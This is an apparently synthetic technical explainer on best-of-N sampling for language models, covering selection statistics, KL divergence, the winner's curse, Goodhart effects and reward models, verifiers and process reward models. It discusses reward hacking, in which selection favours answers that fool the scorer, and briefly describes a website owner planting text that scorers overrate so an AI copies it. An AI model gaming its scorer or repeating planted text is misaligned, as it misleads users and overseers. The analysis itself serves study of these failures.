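# Best-of-N selection: sampling several answers, keeping the highest-scoring one, and over-optimising the scorer

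## What best-of-N selection is

Best-of-N selection is a way to get a better answer from a language model without retraining it. A program samples N answers to the same prompt, scores each one, and returns the answer with the highest score. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the most widely used technique for improving a model's answers at inference time, when the model is answering prompts after training. It often works well, but it can fail because the score only estimates what the user wants. The more answers the program samples, the more likely it is to pick one because its score is inflated.

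The whole procedure fits in three lines:

1. Draw N answers to the prompt from the language model, each independently of the others.
2. Score every answer.
3. Return the answer with the highest score.

The language model in step 1 is the *base model*, and each answer it produces is a *candidate*. The sampling has to be random, so engineers run the model at a positive temperature (the setting that controls how much its choice of words varies). At temperature zero, it would generate essentially the same text N times. With N = 1, the procedure is the same as asking the model once.

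The *scorer* is whatever supplies the scores in step 2. It can be a program that runs unit tests on code, a checker for formal proofs, a second language model instructed to grade, or a network trained for the purpose. An answer's *true quality* is how well it does what the user wants, such as giving a valid proof or helpful advice. Step 3 compares only scores, not true quality, and only the order of the scores matters. Multiplying every score by the same positive constant doesn't change which candidate wins (Sriraman and Block, 2026, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*). A scorer can therefore be far off in absolute terms and still select well, as long as the candidate it ranks highest is a good one.

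### Eight attempts at a sum

Suppose the prompt asks for 487 + 356 + 279, which comes to 1,122, and a small model makes eight attempts at it.

| Attempt | Answer | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,112 | no | 0.62 |
| 2 | 1,122 | yes | 0.81 |
| 3 | 1,022 | no | 0.35 |
| 4 | 1,132 | no | 0.90 |
| 5 | 1,122 | yes | 0.77 |
| 6 | 1,121 | no | 0.48 |
| 7 | 1,012 | no | 0.21 |
| 8 | 1,212 | no | 0.44 |

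Two of the eight attempts are right, but attempt 4 has the highest score, so the program returns its wrong answer, 1,132. Better sampling would not have helped here, since the samples already included the right answer.

Researchers use two figures to distinguish failures of sampling from failures of selection. *Pass@N* is the chance that at least one of N candidates is correct. No selection rule can be more accurate than this, because it can only choose from the answers the model produced. The *selection gap* is the difference between pass@N and the accuracy of the selected answers.

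*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) calls pass@N "coverage" and estimates it from the number of correct attempts at each problem. If c of n attempts are correct, the chance that a random k of them include at least one correct attempt is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For the eight attempts above, this gives 25% for a single attempt and 1 − 15/70, or 79%, for four. The published figure is the average over all the problems in a test.

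Pass@N can rise much more slowly than the single-attempt success rate would suggest. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, gives results on SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering software without its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. If every task had been equally hard for Sol, four independent attempts would have solved about 96% of them. The shortfall means that the tasks vary widely in difficulty for Sol. It solves some almost every time and others almost never, and extra attempts add little in either case.

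The selection gap can be very large. Brown and colleagues took 128 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset and sampled up to 10,000 answers to each from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, pass@N rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They also tried selecting answers by majority vote and with reward models, but the accuracy of the method that improved most rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%, so the gap widened from about 42 percentage points to 57.

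Some of that ceiling is probably luck. In the same work, Pythia-160M, a tiny model that solved 0.27% of MATH problems in one attempt, solved 57% when given 10,000 attempts at each. The test checks only the final answer, which is often a small number that a model will guess with enough attempts. Brown and colleagues note that any model giving every possible text some probability would reach 100% with unlimited samples. Pass@N at very large N is therefore a generous upper bound for selection, because a scorer that judges the working would have no good reason to pick many of the answers that count towards it.

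When an automatic check can determine whether an answer is correct, best-of-N selects a correct answer whenever the samples include one. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs with tests for each fix, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of bugs with one attempt and 56% with 250. Selection keeps all of that gain because the tests identify the successful attempt.

### Reward models and Goodhart's law

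Most requests have no such check, so developers train a scorer. The most common kind is a *reward model*, which predicts which of two answers people would prefer. To build one, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask people to choose between them. They then train a network to give each answer a score r, adjusting it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which answer A beats answer B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Under this model, A wins half the time when the scores are equal and 73% of the time when it leads by one point. A scorer that estimates whether an answer is *correct*, rather than whether people would prefer it, is called a *verifier*.

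Sriraman and Block question in what sense a true numerical reward exists for the reward model to learn if people only supply comparisons. They also stress that developers train reward models on typical answers. The winner of a large best-of-N draw is by construction unusual, at least in its score.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure that tracks a goal well tends to stop tracking it once people make the measure the target. In best-of-N, the score is the measure, and a larger N selects more strongly for a high score. *Over-optimisation* occurs when this selection is so strong that the score keeps rising while true quality falls. Many papers call this reward hacking.

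### Origins

The idea behind best-of-N selection is older than chatbots. Statistical translation systems of the 2000s commonly produced a list of likely translations for each sentence. A second model then reordered the list, using features that took too much computation to include in the original search. Engineers called this reranking. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the subject for statisticians, likewise describes best-of-N as using the reward model "as a reranker rather than as a training objective". Best-of-N draws its candidates independently, whereas a translation system's list came from a single search and was full of near-duplicates, and this difference matters for the statistics.

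The scorers changed from 2020, when Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI selected summaries with a model of human preferences. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues selected solutions to school mathematics problems with a trained verifier, and OpenAI's WebGPT, which answered questions by browsing the web, selected its answers with a reward model. The number of candidates also grew. According to Brown and colleagues, AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for competitive programming, was still improving at a million samples per problem.

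### Present uses

Laboratories use best-of-N, or close relatives of it, when they answer prompts. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) gives the clearest public account. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the equivalent of 256 independent samples per question on GPQA, a test of difficult biology, chemistry and physics questions, and chose among them with a learned scoring model. Claude scored 84.8%, and accuracy kept improving past the point where majority voting levelled off. This was research, and Anthropic did not offer the method to users of the model at the time. OpenAI does sell a product that uses a method of this kind. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 in a setting that uses "parallel test time compute". That phrase also covers majority voting and merging several drafts, so it does not establish how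 Pro arrives at its final answer.

*Command line options*, the reference page for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, lists a setting labelled "best-of-N" that runs between one and four attempts at a cloud task. A later edition of the page, whose examples name a GPT-5.6 model, keeps the setting. The scorer here may well be a person, since OpenAI's launch message, reproduced in the forum post *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*, invites users to look over the solutions and "pick the best approach". A programmer is a far better judge of what she wants than any reward model, but she will not read 256 versions of the same change, so N has to stay small.

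*CodeMonkeys* (2025) automates the choice. The system makes many attempts at each bug, and in each attempt the model writes an edit to the code and a test script. The scripts' results count as votes on the competing edits. In a final run, the model investigates over several turns and selects an edit. CodeMonkeys fixed 57.4% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified this way. Because the same model writes the scripts and the edits, a misreading of the bug can appear in both.

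The third use is choosing training data. Huang and colleagues write that such methods are common throughout the later training of frontier models, citing DeepSeek's 2025 report among others. *Marathoner* (2026) is a simple, large-scale example. Its developers had a strong model, Kimi K3, attempt tasks from a pool of about 53,000 through three agent programs. They kept only the 40,820 runs that passed every unit test and fine-tuned a much smaller model on them. Strictly, this is *rejection sampling*, which keeps every candidate that meets a set standard, whereas best-of-N keeps only the highest-scoring candidate for each prompt.

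*Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) combines the two. A teacher model writes several explanations for each recommendation in the training set, and a scoring model measures how much each one helps to predict the correct item. The developers keep the best explanation unless the customer's history alone predicts the item just as well.

### What it costs

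Best-of-N requires generating N answers and scoring each one, though the base model needs to process the prompt only once. Scoring usually takes less compute than generation, because an ordinary reward model processes a finished answer in one pass. But scoring with a language model that writes a critique before grading can take as much compute as generating another answer.

The obvious alternative to best-of-N is to use the same amount of computing for one long chain of reasoning. Sriraman and Block call this serial scaling, and they call best-of-N parallel scaling. The largest practical difference is waiting time. All N candidates can be generated at once, so with enough hardware the user waits only for the slowest candidate and one scoring step. A chain with N times as many tokens (words or pieces of words) takes at least N times as long to produce, because the model generates each token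 after the one before it.

Parallel sampling also takes somewhat less computing in total than generating one long chain with the same number of tokens. Brown and colleagues approximate the operations per token as 2 × (parameters + 2 × layers × width × context length), where width is the size of the model's internal vectors and context length is the amount of text so far. The parameter term adds up to the same total either way. The context term grows with the text, so its total for one chain N times as long is N times its total for N separate chains. This difference hardly matters for short answers but can matter for very long reasoning.

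Parallel samples can't build on each other, whereas a single long chain of reasoning can find and correct its earlier mistakes. The two methods can be combined. Anthropic's GPQA result used 256 samples with up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning each, which comes to up to about 16 million tokens for one question.

Many attempts from a cheap model can also cost less than one attempt from an expensive model. Brown and colleagues found that, at 2024 prices, five attempts per bug with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 29.62% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total, while single attempts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.70% for $51. The models are long out of date, and the comparison favours repeated sampling because it counts a bug as fixed if any of the five attempts passed the benchmark's own tests. This is equivalent to having a perfect scorer for free. A scorer that makes mistakes would reduce the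 advantage.

If the scorer is bad enough, drawing more candidates makes the selected answer worse. Huang and colleagues used an open reward model to select answers to grade-school mathematics problems. As N grew, accuracy rose at first and then fell, even though the winning scores kept rising. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) found the same pattern with three base models, and concluded that the score alone cannot show where to stop. Anyone who uses the method therefore needs to know how good the selected answer is for a given base model, scorer and N, and when more candidates start to make it worse.

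## What taking the highest score does to the answers and to the errors

Best-of-N changes only which of the base model's answers reach the user, not the model itself. The effect is easiest to work out by first assuming that no two answers tie and that the scorer is perfect, so a higher score always means a better answer, and then adding scoring errors.

### How selection reweights the answers

An answer's *quantile* u is the share of the base model's answers to the same prompt that score lower, so an answer that beats 99% of the others has u = 0.99. The quantile of a single random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest-scoring of N answers falls below u only if all N do, which happens with probability u^N. The derivative of u^N is N·u^(N−1), so best-of-N multiplies the probability of an answer at quantile u by N·u^(N−1).

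With N = 16, an answer at the 0.99 quantile of scores becomes 13.8 times as likely, while the median answer becomes about 2,000 times less likely. The break-even point is the 0.83 quantile, so selection shifts probability from the bottom 83% of answers to the top 17%.

The factor N·u^(N−1) is largest at u = 1, where it equals N, so best-of-N never makes any answer more than N times as likely as it is under the base model. This cap holds even with ties or a bad scorer, because an answer can't be selected unless the base model produces it. The chance that N draws include a particular answer is at most N times its chance in one draw. If the base model gives some answer once in a million attempts, best-of-64 returns it at most once in about 15,600, however high its score. The cap is one reason some researchers consider selection safer than training on the same scores.

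A similar argument gives the *win rate*, the chance that the selected answer beats a fresh one from the base model. The comparison involves N + 1 independent answers, each equally likely to be the best. The fresh answer is the best with probability 1/(N + 1), so the selected answer wins with probability N/(N + 1), which is already 94% at N = 16. Sriraman and Block prove that no other method that only samples and scores answers can achieve a much higher win rate, even with an imperfect scorer.

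### How far the answers move from the base model

Win rate soon gets close to 100% and stops being informative, so researchers more often measure the effect of selection by the *KL divergence* between the selected answers and the base model's. This is the average, over the selected answers, of the logarithm of the factor by which selection multiplied each answer's probability. It is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural, and it is zero if selection has not changed the probabilities. A small value suggests that the selected answers preserve most of what the base model can do, including abilities that the scorer does not measure.

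With the factor N·u^(N−1), the calculation takes one line:

KL = ∫₀¹ N·u^(N−1) · log(N·u^(N−1)) du = log N + (N−1) · ∫₀¹ N·u^(N−1) · log u du = log N − (N−1)/N

The last step uses the winner's average log u, which is −1/N. No factor exceeds N, so the divergence cannot exceed log N. For large N, the formula gives almost exactly one nat less than log N.

| N | Win rate | KL divergence (nats) | Average gain in quality (standard deviations) | Largest possible gain at that KL |
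|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 5.91 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| 60,000 | 99.998% | 10.0 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

(The last two columns assume normally distributed quality.)

The divergence grows very slowly with the number of candidates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) extended an experiment from 1,000 candidates to 60,000, which raised the divergence only from about 6 nats to about 10.

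In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024), Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved that log N − (N−1)/N is only an upper bound on the divergence when the set of possible answers is finite. Researchers had for several years treated it as exact for any language model. The paper's simplest counterexample is a model that answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, with a scorer that prefers 1. As N grows, the probability that the selected answer is 1 rises from 1/2 towards 1, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.17 nats at N = 64 and grows without limit. The win rate also falls short of N/(N + 1), levelling off at 75% because half of the fresh answers are also 1 and a tie counts as half a win.

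Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, explains the gap using the data processing inequality. The formula describes how far the winner's quantile moves. When a range of quantiles belongs to the same answer, the answer alone doesn't show which quantile it came from, and losing that information can reduce a KL divergence but not increase it. The formula is exact if the scores vary continuously and each score belongs to a single answer.

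How much this matters depends on how often the candidates repeat each other. Beirami and colleagues show that if no single answer has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2N(N−1)δ. A model almost never writes the same page of reasoning word for word twice, so δ is tiny and the error is negligible. Short factual answers repeat much more often. When the researchers asked Gemma 9B, a small open model, for the capital of France, the formula was already well off at around 20 candidates. They propose an estimate that also uses the base model's probability of producing the winning answer, and it was close to the true value in their tests. Earlier papers that plotted quality against the formula overstated how far best-of-N moves the answers, so if anything they made the method look worse than it is.

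### How much quality rises

If the quality of the base model's answers follows a normal distribution, the chance that one answer lies more than t standard deviations above average is roughly e^(−t²/2). The best of N candidates will therefore lie near the value of t at which N·e^(−t²/2) = 1, which is t = √(2 log N). This approximation is a little high at practical values of N, giving 2.9 standard deviations at N = 64, where the exact average is 2.3. But it shows that returns diminish, since doubling the gain requires raising N to the fourth power.

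Mroueh proves that if the scores have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, no method can raise the average score by more than √(2·KL) standard deviations, where KL is the KL divergence of the method's answers from the base model's. The table's last column gives this limit, and best-of-N comes within about 0.2 standard deviations of it throughout. Mroueh points out that a better algorithm can't raise the limit, but a base model with a heavier upper tail would, because it produces outstanding answers more often than a normal distribution predicts.

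### Comparison with the optimum of reinforcement learning

The main alternative to selection is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the base model until it produces high-scoring answers by itself. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score, proportional to the KL divergence from the base model, to stop the model from drifting too far. The optimal solution multiplies each answer's probability under the base model by e^(λ·score), then rescales the results to add up to 1. The weaker the penalty, the larger λ is. Statisticians call this reweighting *exponential tilting*.

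Best-of-N multiplies each answer's probability by N·u^(N−1) instead. This factor depends only on the answer's rank, whereas the tilting factor depends on the score itself. The two coincide exactly when the score equals log u, because u^(N−1) equals e^((N−1)·log u).

For other scores the match is approximate. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, proved that best-of-N with N = e^Δ approaches the best solution with a KL limit of Δ as answers get longer. Their proof assumes that the model picks each token independently of the previous ones and that the score adds up over tokens, which no real system satisfies. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) extends the result to models with memory, although there the divergence per token vanishes, not the total. For short answers the two distributions can differ considerably. In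 an example from Beirami and colleagues with only three possible answers, best-of-N and tilting assign clearly different probabilities but achieve almost the same win rate at each KL divergence.

This near-equivalence is useful because nobody can sample from the tilted distribution directly. A program would have to add up the tilted probabilities of every possible continuation just to choose the next token correctly. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) found a substitute that takes far less computation. Their program draws a random number from a Poisson distribution, adds one, and runs best-of-N with that many candidates. When scores are uniformly distributed, this method needs at most 0.007 nats more divergence than exact tilting to reach the same average score.

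The theorems show that best-of-N is a very efficient way to raise the score, whether or not the score is accurate.

### The winner's curse

The simplest imperfect scorer adds random noise, so that score = true quality + error, where the error is normally distributed, averages zero and is independent of quality. This scorer is unbiased across the base model's answers, but it overestimates the winner's quality on average because an answer is more likely to win if its error is positive.

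According to Gao and colleagues, an answer's expected lead over the average in true quality is exactly its lead in score multiplied by Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)). If quality and error have equal variance, this fraction is one half. At N = 64, the winner's score is then about 3.3 units above average, where one unit is the standard deviation of quality. The selected answer's expected quality is half that, about 1.7 units above average, compared with 2.3 under a perfect scorer.

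Economists call this effect the *winner's curse* when it happens in auctions. Each bidder estimates what an oil field is worth, and the highest bidder is usually someone whose estimate was too high. Khalaf and colleagues apply the same term to best-of-N.

The curse makes the winning score misleading, but it doesn't make a larger N harmful. In this model, an answer's expected quality always rises with its score, so true quality keeps rising with N, and picking the top score remains the best choice possible from the scores alone. Selection is less efficient, however, than with a perfect scorer. When the variances are equal, it takes about 100 candidates to get the improvement that a perfect scorer would get from 16.

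Part of a reward model's error comes from having limited training data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a stylised model to calculate how much this limits the gain from selection. In the model, people have made M comparisons between possible answers, and any given answer is relevant to a new prompt with probability p. The comparisons cover at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. Nothing is known about any other answer, so its expected quality is average. The gain therefore can't exceed √(2·log(1 + 2pM)) standard deviations, no matter how many candidates the program draws. Doubling this limit requires raising the amount of data to roughly the fourth power. Real reward models also generalise from the answers in their training data to similar ones, and p represents this only crudely. Still, the model is a good reason to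 expect a scorer trained on few comparisons to stop being useful at a fairly small N.

### Why more candidates can make the answer worse

Plain noise alone cannot make true quality fall as N grows. Let q(u) be the average true quality of the answers at score quantile u. The winner's expected quality is the average of q(u) with weights N·u^(N−1), which concentrate near u = 1 as N grows. If q rises all the way to u = 1, every extra candidate raises the expected quality. But if q drops at the very top, the expected quality eventually falls as N grows, even if the drop covers a tiny share of the answers.

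Suppose a base model gives a good answer 30% of the time and a bad one 69% of the time, and the scorer always ranks good above bad. The remaining 1% are worthless but contain something that makes the scorer rank them above everything else. Best-of-N selects a good answer if no candidate is worthless and at least one is good, which has probability 0.99^N − 0.69^N.

| N | All candidates bad | At least one worthless | A good answer wins |
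|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 1% | 30% |
| 4 | 23% | 4% | 73% |
| 10 | 2% | 10% | 88% |
| 64 | under 0.1% | 47% | 53% |
| 256 | under 0.1% | 92% | 8% |

The success rate of best-of-N peaks at N = 10. From N = 120 on, it is lower than that of asking the model once, even though pass@N, the chance that at least one of the N answers is correct, is practically 100% by then.

An ordinary accuracy test would barely reveal this flaw. When comparing a good answer with a bad or worthless one, the scorer picks the good answer 98.6% of the time. But the test draws its pairs from typical answers, while best-of-N favours the highest-scoring ones.

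Making worthless answers ten times rarer helps a good deal. With 0.1% worthless answers and 69.9% bad ones, success peaks at 98% with 16 candidates, and best-of-N beats a single attempt up to about N = 1,200. The best N rises only from 10 to 16 because, in both cases, the first dozen or so candidates nearly always include a good answer. Further candidates add almost no benefit, and each is another chance to draw a worthless answer.

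### Heavy-tailed errors

A scorer with no special defect can also overrate answers if its errors are occasionally enormous. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the score as true quality plus an independent error, and study how the quality of answers scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. Best-of-N selects answers in much the same way, since its winner typically comes from around the top 1/N of answers by score.

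How expected quality changes as the threshold rises depends on the tails of the error and quality distributions. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, expected quality returns to the base model's average.

If an answer scores 10 units above average, and quality and error are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, the most likely explanation is that each contributed 5. That split is some 70 billion times as likely as average quality with an error of 10, because a normal distribution makes one huge deviation far less likely than two large ones. The result changes if quality stays normal but the error has a heavy tail, with density falling off as 1/x⁴. An error of 10 is then only 16 times rarer than an error of 5. Average quality with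 an error of 10 becomes about 17,000 times as likely as the even split, so a very high score is mostly evidence of a large error.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, describe what happens between these extremes when quality lies between 0 and 1. With a power-law error, such as the 1/x⁴ one above, expected quality first rises as selection gets stronger, then drops sharply back to where it started. Their analysis suggests that even when score and quality have a correlation of 0.99, selecting fewer than about the top 14% of answers (best-of-N with N around 7) may be counterproductive. To select the top 1% safely, the correlation would have to be 0.99995. These figures hold for one family of distributions and can't be applied to any particular scorer, but they show that a high correlation on typical answers doesn't guarantee that strong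 selection will improve quality. The result also depends on the tail of the quality distribution. If it is heavier than the tail of the error, the very highest scores are a better guide to quality than ordinary ones.

If the scorer's errors are unrelated to quality, the selected answers can't be worse on average than the base model's, because a better answer always has a better chance of winning than a worse one. When best-of-N does worse than a single attempt, as in the 1% example, the scorer must be making larger errors in favour of bad answers than of good ones.

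Errors of that sort don't have to be heavy-tailed or obviously biased. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the scorer makes errors only on mediocre answers, those within one standard deviation of average. These errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2, and they average zero at every level of quality. But expected quality still returns to average as selection gets stronger, because very high scores come much more often from mediocre answers with lucky errors than from exceptional answers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a more extreme case, where the error has the same variance at every level of quality but a heavier tail for worse answers, and expected quality falls without limit as selection gets stronger.

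Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy-tailed errors in two open reward models. They scored 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, and 30,000 sequences of random tokens with a smaller reward model built on Pythia 1.4B. Both sets of scores were close to normally distributed. They also searched for text that Starling would score as highly as possible, and the best they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's ordinary answers. So they found little sign of heavy tails. But Gao and colleagues had seen true quality fall under strong selection, and fitted curves to the decline. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are related, so that whatever earns an undeserved high score also tends to make the answer worse. This seems right to me only if their search was thorough enough, and they concede that a stronger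 one might still find heavy tails.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can diverge from a goal, and much of the later work on over-optimisation uses its terms.

The *regressional* effect is the winner's curse. Selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, which yields tall players who are rarely the best available. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable, while *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest to beat, since you can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far to discount a high score. Both are right about best-of-N. If every candidate's score is equally noisy, the discount corrects the estimate of the winner's quality but doesn't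 change the ranking, so the same answer wins. The discount improves the choice only when some scores are known to be noisier than others.

The *extremal* effect occurs when selection reaches answers for which the usual relationship between score and quality no longer holds, as in the 1% example. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The measure may be a simplification that was accurate enough over the range where people observed it, or the relationship itself may change beyond some point, as when the wind is stronger than an instrument was built to measure. A reward model trained on typical answers can fail in either way on the highest-scoring answer from a large sample. *Embedded Agency* notes that these failures are harder to foresee than regressional ones, because behaviour changes sharply as selection gets stronger.

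Selection is enough to produce both of these effects, but the *causal* effect requires someone to intervene. Suppose good answers tend to be longer, so the scorer has come to favour length. If a developer then instructs the base model to write more, scores will rise without the answers getting any better, and length will no longer distinguish the good ones.

The *adversarial* effect requires another party with its own goals that acts knowing someone will select on the measure. For example, a website owner might plant text that the scorer is known to rate highly and that an AI system will copy into its answers. For best-of-N, this can be the most damaging of the four effects because overrated answers may no longer be rare. Overrated answers that make up 1% of the base model's output do little harm at N = 4, but if someone raises their share to 20%, at least one of the four candidates will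 be overrated 59% of the time.

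## How the choice of scorer shapes what is selected

The bad answers that a learned scorer overrates depend mainly on its training data. Five kinds of scorer are common, and all take the prompt and a finished answer as input.

| Scorer | Output | Training data | Cost per candidate | Bad answers it tends to overrate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference reward model | One score | Pairs of answers, with people's choices | One pass over the answer | Long, neatly formatted, confident ones |
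| Outcome verifier | Probability that the final answer is correct | Solutions marked right or wrong | One pass | Wrong solutions that resemble right ones |
| Process reward model | Probability that each step is correct | Solutions with the steps marked | One pass | Ones whose mistake looks like a routine step |
| Generative verifier | A written critique and a verdict | Critiques with correct verdicts, or none | Often as much as another answer | Ones with a mistake the grader would also make |
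| Base model's confidence | Average log-probability of the tokens | None | Almost nothing | The base model's habitual mistakes |

### Preference reward models

People who compare answers to train a reward model rarely have time to check every claim. They judge partly by appearance, so longer, tidier and more confident answers tend to win, and the reward model learns to score those features highly. This does little harm when one answer is plainly better, but among 64 candidates of similar quality, length and tone can decide which one is selected.

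Reward models are also better at judging an answer's overall impression than at checking its details. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether scorers could find the one good answer among four, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The best scorer, a reward model called Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, found the only on-topic answer 98.4% of the time. When the prompt included an exact constraint, such as avoiding the letter u, it found the only compliant answer 66.3% of the time. Another reward model, QRM-Gemma-2-27B, scored 95.4% and 37.2% on the same two tests. A short program can check constraints like these, and the researchers used such programs to build the test.

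Some preference models compare two answers directly instead of giving each a score. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes the simplest way to use one for best-of-N, which is to put the candidates in random order, compare the first two, and then compare each winner with the next candidate. This takes N − 1 comparisons. The order can affect which answer is selected, because the model may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

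### Scoring the outcome and scoring the steps

To train an outcome verifier, developers sample many solutions to problems with known answers and mark each solution by its final answer. This needs no human labellers, but it marks a solution as correct even when faulty reasoning happens to reach the right answer. A single mark per solution also gives the verifier little information about where the error in a wrong solution is.

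A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI trained one on about 800,000 human labels, covering 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and, for most of the data, stopped at the first mistake. The researchers mostly gave them solutions that reached a wrong answer but scored highly under the current version of the model, which best-of-N would wrongly select. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing solutions at random.

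Human labels are expensive, so later developers have looked for substitutes. *LeanPRM* (2026) gets its labels from the proof checker Lean. It describes an earlier system, Math-Shepherd, that samples several continuations from each step and bases the step's label on how often they reach the right answer. This method can give a wrong step a good label if the model often recovers from it.

Best-of-N needs one score per solution, so the program has to combine the step scores. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, treating the result as the probability that every step is correct. The main alternative is to take the minimum, so that a solution is only as good as its weakest step. The two rules can disagree:

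| Solution | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps, each scoring 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 40 steps, each scoring 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| 9 steps scoring 0.99 and one scoring 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The product penalises long solutions, so here it ranks the short solution with a doubtful step above the long one without any. In practice the choice matters little. Lightman and colleagues, selecting from 1,860 candidates per problem, got 78.2% accuracy with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

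### The 2023 comparison

Lightman and colleagues sampled candidates from a fine-tuned version of GPT-4's base model and compared three ways of choosing among them: an outcome verifier, the process reward model, and majority voting, which returns the most common final answer. On 500 problems from the MATH dataset, the outcome verifier did slightly better than majority voting. The process reward model did much better than both, and its lead grew as N increased to 1,860.

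They also tested all three on recent exam questions, with 100 candidates for each question:

| Exam | Questions | Outcome verifier | Process reward model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10/12 (competition mathematics) | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

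The outcome verifier did worse than majority voting on all three school subjects. It did better overall only because of the competition problems, where the most common answer was usually wrong.

A good scorer can find answers that voting would almost never return. The base model simplified tan 100° + 4 sin 100° correctly in only 0.1% of attempts, or about two in 1,860, and the process reward model gave a correct one the top score. The reward model also made mistakes, including one on a probability problem. Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the two bags are to end up with the same contents. The solution counted five favourable outcomes out of 30, but there are ten, because Bob has two balls of the colour that Alice moved. The reward model missed this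 error, which reads like an ordinary counting step.

The main comparison wasn't entirely fair, because the two scorers had different training data. The researchers trained smaller scorers on identical solutions, labelled by the large process reward model instead of humans. Step labels still gave the best results with 500 candidates. They also trained an outcome verifier on labels that counted a solution as correct only if the large model accepted every step. This verifier beat one trained on final answers alone, which suggests that solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning harm an outcome verifier.

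### Verifiers that reason before grading

A *generative verifier* is a language model that writes a critique of an answer before giving its verdict. The score is usually the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" at the verdict, often averaged over several critiques. Developers can prompt an ordinary model to do this (called LLM-as-a-judge) or fine-tune one.

*Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduces ThinkPRM, a verifier fine-tuned on 1,000 critiques. A reasoning model wrote the critiques about solutions from the dataset of Lightman and colleagues, and the researchers kept ones whose verdicts matched the human label on every step. The critiques contained about 8,000 step labels, compared with 712,000 for an ordinary process reward model trained for comparison. Although ThinkPRM was trained only on mathematics, it beat that model by 8 points on physics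 questions from GPQA with 32 candidates. The test had 86 questions, so the lead amounts to about seven of them, and the researchers added up the scores of matching answers instead of keeping the single highest-scoring one.

Without fine-tuning, the same kind of model was much less reliable. Khalifa and colleagues found that changing a few words of the instructions could move its score on a verification test by 3 to 4 points. Some of its critiques never finished, and others solved the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution. Even ThinkPRM had weaknesses. Its scores clustered near 0 and 1, and once it had marked one step as wrong, it was more likely to mark later steps as wrong.

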